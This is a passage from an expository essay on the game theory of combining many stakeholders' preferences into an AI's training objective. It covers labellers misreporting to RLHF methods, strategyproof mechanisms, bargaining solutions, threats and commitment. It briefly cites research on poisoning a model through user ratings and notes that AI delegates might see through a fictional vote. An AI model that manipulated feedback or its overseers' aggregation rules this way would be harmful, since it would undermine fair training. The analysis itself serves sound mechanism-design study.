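Making the worst-off labeller as well off as possible doesn't solve the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar example for MaxMin-RLHF, a method that takes this approach. A labeller pretends to hate the compromise, so she appears to be the worst off under it, and the method switches to the answer she wanted.

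A false report can also do far more damage than these examples suggest. Their proof uses a feature that nobody cares about, and the following numbers show how it works. Ten labellers want accuracy, each with a weight of 1. The eleventh wants answers to mention her home town. Nobody cares about exclamation marks. The method accepts weights of up to 10, and it must choose between two answers:

| | Accurate answer | Excited answer |
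|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 0 |
| Mentions of the home town | 0 | 0.01 |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | 10.1 |
| Total utility, if all are honest | 100 | 0.01 |
| Total, if the eleventh labeller claims a weight of 10 on exclamation marks | 100 | 101 |

The excited answer wins, so the eleventh labeller gains a hundredth of a unit and the others lose everything. She succeeds because nobody else has a reason to label against exclamation marks, and she claims the high weight by labelling consistently. When two answers differ by one exclamation mark, she picks the more excited one practically every time, while each honest labeller picks an answer with one more unit of accuracy only 73% of the time.

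Normalising the weights so that nobody's could exceed 1 would prevent this result, because one labeller could no longer outweigh ten. A labeller could still use the simpler trick of pretending to dislike feature 2, if the false report fell within the limits.

### What strategyproof training costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also found a limit on strategyproof methods, which are those that never let a labeller gain by misreporting. In the worst case, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labellers. With 100 labellers, the limit is 1%, and more data does not raise it.

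The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each option becomes an answer, and each voter becomes a labeller who ranks the answers as the voter ranked the options. A strategyproof training method would therefore be a strategyproof voting rule. By Gibbard's theorem, such a rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that can only choose between two fixed options.

Such a lottery does badly for some preferences. Suppose each of 100 labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice yields a total of 99, but a dictator picks her own favourite, which yields about 1. If there are enough answers, rules limited to two fixed options do no better, because the pair will almost never include the shared second choice. This is a larger version of the two-voter case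 in which random dictatorship missed the compromise.

The bound describes the worst arrangement of preferences, and few real groups would have 100 different favourites and share a single, nearly perfect second choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated much smaller losses when they used real data. But a developer can't promise that a method is both strategyproof and close to the best for every possible group.

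### A median of everyone's weights

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best fits a labeller's choices.)

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights, and do this for every combination of weights within the margins.
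4. Score each possible way the model could behave by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the behaviour with the best score.

The main assumption is that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. If so, the best policy turns a feature all the way up when its median weight is positive and all the way down when it is negative. A labeller who wants more politeness gains nothing by exaggerating, for the same reason that exaggeration doesn't move a median on a line. This argument fails if features are linked, as accuracy and brevity often are.

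Even then the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can give a median the wrong sign, and a false report might happen to correct it. With high probability, the most that a labeller can gain is roughly proportional to

√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. Four times as many comparisons would halve the limit. The comparisons also have to cover the features well. If a labeller never sees two answers that differ in politeness, her choices reveal nothing about how much she values it.

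The shortfall from the best average welfare is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

again with high probability and if the data cover the best policy well. The first term falls as more labellers join, but the second rises. To keep the second term steady when the number of labellers doubles, each labeller must make four times as many comparisons.

The welfare guarantee seems weaker than this formula suggests. The first term measures the gap between the median and average weights, and the proof treats that gap as vanishing in large groups. The gap does vanish if the weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not if they are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, the average weight on mentioning grants is 1.2, while the median is −1 no matter how many labellers take part. The method would avoid rewarding intensity but would also leave the low-income students with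 no more influence than they had under pooling.

### Paying labellers or changing their weights

If participants can make payments, a developer can still add up their utilities and charge them for their influence. The best-known scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant the total loss her participation causes the others.

For example, one person might be willing to pay $3 for blunt chatbot answers, while two others would each pay $1 for gentle ones. Blunt answers win, and the first person pays $2, the total value the others lose. Claiming $30 would change neither the result nor her payment. If blunt answers were worth only $1 to her, she could still win by claiming $3, but she would pay $2 for something worth $1. As under quadratic voting, actually coming to value them at $3 would be no better a bargain by her original valuation.

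*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) adapts this idea to training. Each group reports its reward model and size, and the payments make it best for the group to report both truthfully. However, the right payments can be difficult to calculate. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) considers advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's replies. It rejects standard VCG because that requires finding the exact best outcome, which is intractable when the outcome is a whole language model and hard even when it is a single reply.

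Kleine Buening and colleagues regard payments as often impractical. Advertisers expect to pay, but it would be odd to charge low-income students for telling an admissions assistant about grants they need, especially since measuring utility in dollars favours the rich.

Some payment schemes could instead discourage extreme reports, including honest ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, which pays people for subjective answers that nobody can check against the truth. In the simplest version, a labeller earns money when her answer matches another labeller's. This encourages effort, but a labeller with unusual values would earn more by guessing what other people think than by reporting her own view.

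Reweighting rewards accurate labellers with influence instead of money. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a scheme by Hao and Duan in which labellers give feedback in turn, and the developer gradually gives more weight to the most accurate of them. This gives labellers a reason to be truthful when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a program runs. It is less clear what accuracy would mean when they disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be.

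*Aggregation* suggests weighting labels by their estimated quality or consistency, which could protect a model from tired or careless labellers. But the fit already gives consistent labellers more influence, and weighting by consistency would give them still more. This would favour people who never reconsider a question, possibly at the expense of those whose answers vary because they see two sides to it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts.

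### Whether labellers have a reason to bother

One objection is that most labellers are doing a job under the company's guidelines, may never use the finished model, and have little to gain by distorting it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, contractors managed more than 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions. Their instructions included penalising answers in the wrong language. If each labeller had supplied an equal share of the labels and the model had followed a randomly chosen label for each answer, each labeller would have decided about one answer in 6,400.

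There is good reason to doubt that paid labellers commonly plot to change a model's values. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but understanding a rule isn't enough to make someone care about the result. Paid labellers may be more tempted to save effort. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models labellers as choosing both their effort and their truthfulness. Inattention is also a problem. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. People who miss such a change are unlikely to be following a careful plan, though the experiment did not test for strategy.

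The objection is weaker when feedback comes from people with a stake in the result. Companies also collect ratings from ordinary users, some of whom have products to sell or causes to promote. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that one user, using only prompts and ratings, could change what a model told other people. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) used simulations to show that public rankings of models, which also rely on people's comparisons, can be manipulated. Neither paper shows how many people attempt this. Participants in public consultations on AI rules may also care much more about the outcome than paid labellers do.

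Training on human feedback rewards consistency even when nobody is trying to exploit that, because labelling guidelines are designed to make labellers consistent. HelpSteer3-Preference asked people who judged computer code to consider whether it contained enough explanatory comments. If every labeller followed such an instruction every time, the reward model would score code with comments much higher than code without them, even if the labellers hardly cared.

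## Bargaining solutions: large appetites, risk tolerance and threats

In bargaining theory, a *solution* is a formula that takes each party's utilities and the disagreement point and returns one agreement. A designer could apply such a formula to the utilities a training process had estimated for each stakeholder, without any actual bargaining.

The best-known bargaining solutions ignore the scale of each party's utilities, so nobody gains by caring more about everything. But a party can gain by being harder to satisfy, by being more willing to risk having no deal, or by having less to lose if there is none.

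### Who gets the larger slice

Consider again the cake that Ann and Ben had to divide. Ann's utility equals her share, x, and Ben's is the square root of his. If they can't agree, both get nothing. The Nash solution picks the share that maximises

x × √(1 − x)

At an equal split, Ann's utility is 0.5 and Ben's is about 0.71. Moving 1% of the cake from Ben to Ann raises her utility by 2% and lowers his by about 1%, so the product of their utilities rises. Further transfers keep raising it until her percentage gain equals his percentage loss, which happens when Ann has two thirds of the cake.

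The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives each party the same fraction of the highest utility it could get. For Ann and Ben, that maximum is 1, the value of the whole cake, so the solution sets x equal to √(1 − x) and Ann gets about 0.62 of the cake. Both solutions favour her less than the sum of normalised utilities, which gave her three quarters, but all three give her more than half because a small slice gives Ben a large share of his maximum utility.

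Utility is usually measured with gambles, so the same curves also describe attitudes to risk. Ben would accept a quarter of the cake instead of a coin toss for all of it, while Ann would accept no less than half. In 1930 the economist Frederik Zeuthen gave a reason why this should matter in a negotiation. Suppose Ann demands 60% and Ben insists on an equal split. Ann can take 50% for certain or hold out for 60%, and she will hold out if the chance of losing the deal is below about 17%. Ben can take 40% for certain or hold out for 50%, but he will hold out only if the chance is below about 11%, so he has more reason to give way.

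The pattern is general. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under both solutions, a party does better if its opponent is replaced by a more risk-averse one with the same preferences over riskless outcomes (Kıbrıs 2002, *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*). Later work extended this result to larger groups.

Roth and Rothblum found exceptions in 1982, in cases where the agreement is itself a gamble that could leave someone worse off than no deal. Suppose Ann and Ben are considering a project with an even chance of success. If it succeeds, they share a profit of 4 units. If it fails, Ben alone loses 1 unit. If neither of them minds risk, the Nash solution gives Ben 2.5 units of the profit. If a lost unit hurts Ben twice as much as a gained unit helps him, the solution gives him 3 units, to make up for the project being worth less to him. In such cases, people have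 a reason to appear more averse to risk than they are. Agreeing on an AI objective could well be such a case, since people would have to adopt the objective before they knew how it would turn out.

### Exaggerating an appetite

When people are bargaining only over a cake, they can gain by claiming a larger appetite than they have. Suppose Ben is now dividing the cake with Carl, who has the same square-root utility. Each can report his utility honestly or claim that, like Ann, he values every crumb equally.

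| | Ben's share | Carl's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only Ben exaggerates | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Both exaggerate | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) showed that when two parties divide a single good, claiming the least risk-averse utility allowed is a dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the other party claims). If neither may claim to enjoy risk, both claim Ann's risk-neutral utility and split the good equally.

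This is partly because, in a problem like this one, the Nash solution always gives each party at least half of the highest utility that party claims it could get. Someone who claims to be satisfied by a quarter of the cake may therefore get only a little. But someone who claims that every crumb counts equally must get at least half the cake to reach half of their highest utility. If both parties make that claim, neither can get more than half.

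So if Ben and Carl both exaggerate, the effects cancel out. If only Ben does, Carl's slice shrinks by a third. A designer who expects people to exaggerate and is content with an equal split would still have to worry about stakeholders who are too honest or too poorly informed to exaggerate.

When Ann and Ben can exaggerate their appetites, the result changes from two thirds for Ann and one third for Ben to an equal split. Ann already has the largest appetite she is allowed to claim, so only Ben can exaggerate. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, objects that the outcome therefore favours the more risk-averse party, and questions why someone willing to lie would stop at claiming to be risk-neutral.

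Gómez therefore lets the parties also claim to enjoy gambling. If they claim to enjoy it so much that the Nash solution no longer applies, a coin toss decides who gets the whole cake. There is then no dominant strategy, and any division that gives Ben between a quarter and a half can be an equilibrium. If Ann can commit to her claim first, she can hold him to a quarter, which is worth no more to him than the coin toss. If he can commit first, he gets half. The reassuring result thus depends on limiting what people can claim, which a designer who infers preferences from behaviour may be unable to do.

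Ben could also actually become harder to satisfy. He would be just as pleased with the extra cake, by his present standards, as if he had lied. But if Ben and Carl both became harder to satisfy, each would still get half the cake and would enjoy it less. Half would be worth 0.5 to each of them instead of 0.71, if the whole cake were still worth 1. If both had only lied, their false claims could cancel out, and each would enjoy his half as much as before.

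### Pretending to want what the other side wants

When people are dividing more than one good, they can also misreport which goods they like. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing an orchard and a vineyard, both of which can be split. Ann values the orchard at 3 and the vineyard at 1, while Ben values the orchard at 1 and the vineyard at 3. If both are honest, the Nash solution gives Ann the orchard and Ben the vineyard, so each has a utility of 3.

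Now suppose Ben claims to value the orchard at 3 and the vineyard at 2. He keeps the vineyard and also gets a sixth of the orchard. His true utility rises to about 3.17, and Ann's falls to 2.5. Leaving her most of the orchard looks like a large sacrifice, so the formula compensates him for it. This is the trick from the 2010 discussion, in which an AI asked for 12 units of something so that it could trade 6 of them away. Ben gains from this misreport by making his tastes look closer to Ann's, not more extreme.

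Ann can misreport her preferences too. As under relative utilitarianism, one equilibrium then gives each party what they would buy with equal incomes. Sobel showed this in 1981 for a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. In this example, Ann gets the orchard and Ben gets the vineyard, as when both were honest.

Both of them reach this result by hiding their real tastes and claiming that the orchard and the vineyard are worth the same to them. The Nash solution then guarantees Ben at least half of the total value he claims. Ann can have anything that leaves him that much, and her best option is the orchard. Since these claims make many divisions look equally good, Sobel's model also lets the parties say which of those divisions they want.

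Other equilibria can exist, and Kıbrıs warns that manipulated outcomes can be inefficient, meaning that another division would make everyone better off. He extends Sobel's analysis to larger groups and to public goods, which everyone shares, as they would an AI's objective. The public-good version has a similar favourable equilibrium, in which each party contributes according to what the good is worth to them.

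However, the parties in this model bargain over both how much of the public good to produce and who pays for it. Kıbrıs assumes that everyone prefers having some of both the public good and their own private good to lacking either. Without this assumption, the result can fail even with two parties. It offers no reassurance to a group that has to choose an AI's values with nothing else to trade.

### What happens without a deal

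Suppose now that Ann and Ben both have utilities equal to their shares of the cake. If Ann's utility without a deal is a and Ben's is b, the Nash solution maximises (x − a) × (1 − x − b), which gives Ann a share of

(1 + a − b) / 2

as long as this is between 0 and 1.

| | Ann's utility without a deal | Ben's utility without a deal | Ann's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has anything to fall back on | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
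| Ann has another offer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ann can hurt Ben at no cost to herself | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ann can hurt Ben at some cost to herself | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

Ann gains as much by making a failure to agree worse for Ben as by making it better for herself. Even a threat that would hurt her is worthwhile if it would hurt him more and he believes it. The threat changes the agreement without her having to carry it out.

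When a formula combines the values in an AI system, it may not be obvious what would happen without a deal, so someone has to choose this "disagreement point". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss this choice for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as bargaining parties and give each one power in proportion to the person's confidence in it. Possible disagreement points include doing nothing, the worst available outcome for each theory, and a lottery over which theory determines the decision.

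Using the worst available outcome can let an option that nobody would choose determine the result. In an example from the paper, a donor must choose among four grant applications. He is torn between a theory that counts the welfare of all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
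| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he finds the two theories equally plausible. Without the rat experiments, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and the disease proposal wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, while the other two score 0. With the experiments, the worst outcomes are −50 and 0, and cash wins with 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease proposal. Including the experiments moves the result against the theory that gives weight to rats, because disagreement now looks so much worse by that theory's standards.

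As a remedy, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the disagreement point without considering any option that is worse than another for every party. This excludes the rat experiments, but not a bad outcome that at least one party really wants.

### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) described a less formal way of bargaining between moral theories, developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability of being true. The delegates bargain and then vote. To combine many people's values, a designer could give each person the same number of delegates.

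If delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, a bloc with 51% of them would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom and Ord avoid this by having the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. A theory with 10% of the delegates then has something to offer, because its votes could decide the outcome. The option with the most votes actually wins, so nobody has to accept the result of an unlucky draw.

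In a moral parliament, each theory's delegates can use their votes to bargain over the issues that matter most under that theory. In Bostrom's example, someone gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism. The delegates might agree that this person should live mostly for themselves but give part of their income to research on existential risks.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a numerical example of such a trade, using the Nash solution. Jenny, who gives equal weight to two theories, must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction.

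| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund work on extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund work on extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she considers both questions together, the Nash solution can be the second row, which follows each theory on the question that is more important according to that theory. If she considers them separately, the solution is to toss a coin for each. Bargaining over a package therefore lets a party get its way on an issue it cares strongly about, in exchange for giving way on another.

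Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, argue that basing a moral theory's number of delegates only on its probability protects the parliament from domination by theories that claim enormous stakes. A theory can't gain more influence overall by treating every decision as vital.

Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would eventually notice that the lottery was fictional. They reply that the moral parliament is imaginary, so we can stipulate that its delegates don't know. They suggest we could also stipulate that the delegates have no incentive to misrepresent their preferences. But stakeholders in an AI system are real people, and a designer can't stipulate what they know or how honest they are. If capable AI systems acted as the delegates, they might also work out how the votes were really counted.

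### Threats and a floor under them

Letting every vote affect a policy's chance of winning also lets small groups make threats. Suppose one delegate out of 100 threatens to vote for a policy that would be disastrous for everyone else, with a utility of −1,000. The others think this vote would create a 1% chance of disaster, an expected loss of about 10 units. If they believe the threat, they should agree to any demand that would bring them a loss smaller than this. Under ordinary majority voting, they could ignore the threat.

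Yudkowsky worried about this kind of threat, and Wei Dai suggested a reply in the 2010 discussion. A designer could set a minimum for each delegate's utility, equal to its utility in the status quo, which in his scheme is the random draw. Any outcome worse than the draw would then count as no worse than the draw, so a threat of disaster would have no effect.

The floor limits threats but has several problems, one of which is that it doesn't eliminate them. In a group of two, suppose Ben's utility is 1 if his AI wins the draw and 0 if Ann's does. The draw is worth 0.5 to him, so the designer sets his floor at 0.5. Ben's AI then counts a world shaped by Ann's AI as 0.5 instead of 0, which makes the draw worth 0.75 to it. A disaster counts as only 0.5, so a threat of disaster still has some force. Raising the floor to 0.75 would make the draw worth 0.875, and so on. The gap would close only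 when the floor reached 1, and Ben's AI would then be indifferent between all outcomes.

The floor also makes Ben's AI reckless. Suppose a plan has an even chance of producing his ideal world or a disaster with a utility of −100. Its expected utility for Ben is −49.5, but with a floor of 0.5, his AI would value the plan at 0.75 and prefer it to a certain outcome worth 0.7.

A designer could avoid both problems by applying the floor to the expected utility of a whole plan instead of to each possible outcome. The draw would stay at 0.5, and the reckless plan would count as no better. But Ben's AI would no longer maximise expected utility, which the Nash solution assumes it does. It would also have no reason to prefer the draw to a disaster. If Ann's AI carried out its threat anyway, Ben would suffer the full harm, even though his AI had been instructed to disregard it.

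None of these versions protects Ben if the status quo itself becomes worse because of what Ann wants. Suppose they are again dividing something with a total value of 1, and the draw is worth 0.5 to each. The formula gives them equal shares. Now suppose Ann comes to take a slight pleasure in Ben's misery. If her AI won the draw, it would create a world that was worth −1 to him instead of 0. The draw is now worth nothing to Ben on average and still about 0.5 to Ann, so her share rises to

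(1 + 0.5 − 0) / 2 = 0.75

Ann has made no threat, and reading her mind would only confirm what she wants. A floor set at the value of the draw doesn't protect Ben, because the draw is already worse for him. So bargaining can reward extreme preferences if the disagreement point depends on what each person would do with complete control. Someone whose ideal world is terrible for others can then get more from them in exchange for not creating it.

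### A solution that resists threats

LessWrong's *values handshakes* lists a 2022 post in which a writer using the name Diffractor proposed a more threat-resistant approach, the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"). This approach starts from what each party would do to benefit themselves and ignores actions they would take only to hurt the other.

In the simplest case, only Ben can act, but Ann can pay him. The action that is best for him gives him 41 units and Ann none. Another action would produce 60 units in total. Under the ROSE value, Ann pays him just enough to choose the second action, so he ends up with 41 units and she gets 19.

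Suppose Ben can also destroy 100 units of Ann's utility without losing any of his own. If this threat sets the disagreement point, his payoff under the Nash solution rises from 50.5 to 100.5, and Ann gives up more than the project is worth. His payoff under the ROSE value is still 41, because he would gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

When both parties can act, the ROSE value averages two cases, Ann moving first and Ben moving first. The first party picks the action that can leave them with the most after giving the other enough to cooperate. The other party then proposes the plan with the highest total value, gives the first party what they could already have secured, and keeps the rest.

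The ROSE value also gives less weight to a large appetite. In the original cake problem, it gives Ann about 0.56 of the cake, compared with 0.67 under the Nash solution. At that division, Ann is 0.44 units short of the utility she would get from the whole cake, and Ben is 0.33 short. Each unit of utility Ann gained would lower Ben's utility by 0.75, and the two shortfalls are equal when converted at that rate.

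ROSE doesn't stop every threat. Ann might find an action that would make every response except giving in bad for Ben. ROSE still rewards such conditional threats, though the reward depends on how much Ann gains from Ben's surrender, not on how much she could hurt him. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE outcomes, so the parties would have to agree on one. Diffractor later reported a candidate solution that would resist conditional threats, but said that it needed much more work.

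### When one person in a hundred decides

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt asked whether bargaining prevents what they call *fanaticism*, in which someone bases her decisions on a theory she thinks very unlikely because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. In one of their examples, a woman is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so if she multiplies probabilities by stakes, she may conclude that she should devote her life to helping them.

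The Nash solution is more resistant to this, because multiplying one theory's utilities by a billion doesn't change the result. If there are only two options and the disagreement point gives each theory the utility of its worse option, a theory with 1% probability has a 1% chance that its preferred option is chosen. A utility monster would get no extra weight under this rule either.

However, a small party can still dominate if the others have much more to lose from disagreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition for this, and it has a simple form in a group of 100 people. Suppose 99 of them want option A and one wants option B. Each person's utility is 1 if they get their way and 0 if they don't. Without a deal, the dissenter would be no worse off than under A, but everyone else would be worse off than under B. The Nash solution chooses a lottery between the two options:

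| How much worse no deal is than B, for each of the 99 | Chance of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 99 or more | 100% |

This happens because the Nash solution compares proportional gains. If failing to reach a deal would be a catastrophe for the 99, even option B is a huge improvement for them, and getting A as well would add only about 1% to their gain. For the dissenter, B is the only thing worth having. B can therefore win even if the dissenter cares about it no more than the others care about A, as long as the dissenter is much less afraid of disagreement.

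Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet their condition, since that depends partly on how one chooses the disagreement point. They also doubt that fanaticism is always a mistake. They tentatively prefer at least one version of the weighted sum to bargaining, partly because the Nash solution can give different answers depending on whether someone like Jenny considers her decisions separately or together.

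Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection concerns compromise. When a donor is torn between two theories that favor different charities, the Nash solution can recommend splitting the money, which many people find attractive. But if each theory's utility rises by the same amount with every dollar its charity receives, the Nash solution ranks the split equally with a suitably weighted coin toss that gives one charity all the money. They doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin toss.

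## Refusing to move: commitment, vetoes and consensus

The bargaining solutions assume that each party would accept any deal that is better for them than no deal. An inflexible person, like the man who refuses to reopen the question of the chatbot's setting, may reject such a deal. His inflexibility shows only over time, as other people make him offers, wait for his answer or bring him new arguments. Whether he gains from it depends on how they respond.

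### Winning by giving up a choice

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by removing their own freedom to concede. In his account, there is usually a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Each side would accept its worst deal in that range if it had to, and each knows this about the other, so no deal in the range is an obvious place to stop. But if one side can no longer concede, the other must accept its terms or go without a deal.

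Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller knows this, and the buyer wants to pay $16,000. The buyer needs to make it true that he will not pay more, because a true claim is easier to prove than a false one. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house would then be worth only $16,000 to him. Or he could make a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, so the seller can believe his refusal.

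| | Value of the house to the buyer | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pays all that it is worth to him | $20,000 | $20,000 | 0 |
| He moves his business | $16,000 | $16,000 | 0 |
| He makes the bet | $20,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 |

Moving the business is a kind of adoption, and he gains nothing from it because he ends up with a house he values less. The bet works because it changes only what he would lose by giving way, not his tastes.

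This works only if the seller sees the commitment and has not already made their own. If the seller has sworn to take no less than $19,000, neither can move and there is no sale. Schelling imagines people who bargain by letter, where a promise binds its writer on signing but the other side learns of it only on delivery, so two such letters can cross in the post. The seller might also undo the buyer's commitment by paying the third party to cancel the bet.

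Schelling noted that a negotiator can also send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. An AI delegate would suit this role because its owner could publish and lock its instructions. In Wei Dai's scheme, where AIs negotiate for their owners, the first owner to do this might get most of the gains, but if two owners did it at once, both might get nothing. This is an inference from Schelling's argument, not an experimental finding.

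Many commitments depend on reputation, so they need an audience. Schelling's examples include union officials who stir up their members before wage talks. Officials who want $2 but expect an offer of $1.60 persuade the members that management could pay $2, and perhaps that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. Management can then see that the officials would risk their jobs by accepting less. The officials may be acting tactically, but the members really do come to demand more. Schelling adds that parties who fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret, which suggests that a designer could weaken such commitments by keeping stakeholders' positions private.

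### Imitating obstinate people

Few people can make an enforceable bet about their own behaviour, but anyone can act as if they will never give way. Others may believe them if some people really never do. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) analysed how two parties divide something worth 1 when each has a small chance of being obstinate. An obstinate party always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and rejects anything less. A flexible party wants as much as possible but loses by waiting. Neither party knows whether the other is obstinate.

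In this model, a flexible party who admits to being flexible does best to accept her opponent's demand at once, because he can keep pretending to be obstinate. So flexible people start by making the demand an obstinate person would make, and then each waits for the other to give in.

Suppose Ann and Ben each demand 0.6, each has a 1% chance of being obstinate, and each loses 5% of the value of a deal for every week it takes. If Ann gives in now, she gets 0.4. If she waits another week, she loses about 5% of that, or 0.02, but she gains 0.2 if Ben gives in. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if Ben's chance of giving in that week is at least 10%. In equilibrium, each has a 10% chance of giving in each week, because Ann would never give in if Ben's chance were higher and would give in immediately if it were lower.

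With each week that neither party concedes, each looks more likely to be obstinate. The probability that a given party is obstinate rises from 1% at the start to 10% after about 23 weeks and 100% after 46, by which time any flexible party has given in. Most negotiations end much sooner, half of them within three and a half weeks. Only one in 10,000 never ends, because both parties are obstinate.

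A flexible party expects 0.4, because giving in at the start is one of her best strategies and would bring her that much. An equal split would have given Ann and Ben 0.5 each. Together they expect about 0.8, so delay destroys about a fifth of the value. In general, if both demand a share a, then a flexible party expects 1 − a and the total loss is slightly more than 2a − 1.

An obstinate Ann would do slightly worse than a flexible Ann who imitates her, expecting 0.3996 instead of 0.4, because the imitator gives in once she is sure that Ben never will. A flexible Ann therefore has no reason to become obstinate if she can pretend to be for as long as it is useful.

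Being *thought* more obstinate than the other side is much more valuable. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, gives a formula for how often the weaker party must give in at the very start. If Ann and Ben differ only in how likely they are to be obstinate, and Ann is the likelier, Ben gives in immediately with probability

1 − (Ben's chance of being obstinate) / (Ann's chance of being obstinate)

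| Chance that Ann is obstinate | Chance that Ben is obstinate | Chance that Ben gives in at once | What a flexible Ann expects | What a flexible Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 1% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4% | 1% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.40 |

If Ben knew for certain that Ann was obstinate, he would give in immediately unless he was obstinate too, and her expected reward would rise from about 0.4 to almost 0.6. Reading people's values accurately would therefore expose bluffers, but it would also increase the reward for real obstinacy.

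The model does not reward greed in the same way, and a firm but modest demand does better than a firm and extreme one. Suppose Ann still demands 0.6 but Ben demands only 0.55, with everything else equal. Ann would get 0.45 by giving in, so she loses more by waiting, and she will wait only if Ben is quicker to give in. But the quicker a flexible Ben would give in, the sooner she concludes from his silence that he is obstinate. As a result, Ann gives in immediately 40% of the time. If each had only a one-in-a-million chance of being obstinate, she would do so 78% of the time.

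Abreu and Gul show that this competition can remove the delay. When obstinacy is very rare and people can imitate many different demands, the parties choose demands that are almost compatible and settle quickly. They divide the value in inverse proportion to how fast each loses value by waiting. If Ben loses 10% of his value each week and Ann loses 5% of hers, Ann gets two thirds. A lasting loss of a fifth requires two evenly matched parties with no more modest demand to imitate.

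They also discuss a variant by the economist Kambe in which everyone starts out flexible. Each party makes any demand it likes, perhaps as a tactic, and then has a known chance of becoming attached to it and unable to accept less. As this chance approaches zero equally for both sides, each side's share is again inversely proportional to its impatience. In this limit, it therefore makes little difference whether the obstinacy was there from the start or developed during bargaining.

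The economists Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in an article also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested the original model in the laboratory by introducing obstinate players. Some participants imitated these players, as the theory predicts, while others opened with modest demands that were compatible with the obstinate ones. But participants made aggressive demands more often, and their conflicts lasted longer, than the model predicts. The experiment is good evidence that people pretend to be stubborn when they know that stubborn players are around, but not that they become stubborn, since they were dividing money and had no convictions at stake.

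### Tough negotiators, human and artificial

Ann and Ben lose only time by holding out, but being tough can also make talks fail. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020, unpublished) describes two people who each choose a level of toughness, x₁ and x₂. In its first example, the first person's share is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), and talks fail with probability (x₁ + x₂)/12. If they fail, both people get nothing.

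| Ann's toughness | Ben's toughness | Chance of breakdown | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 17% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2.46 | 1 | 29% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ann gains by becoming tougher while Ben stays mild, and 2.46 is her best reply to him. But Ben has the same reason to toughen up. In the equilibrium, shown in the last row, they reach a deal only half the time and split the value equally when they do. The 50% figure comes from the formula Rasmusen chose, and the paper gives other formulas under which breakdown is rare. All of these formulas limit toughness, because the person with the larger share loses more if the talks fail and so has less reason to push further.

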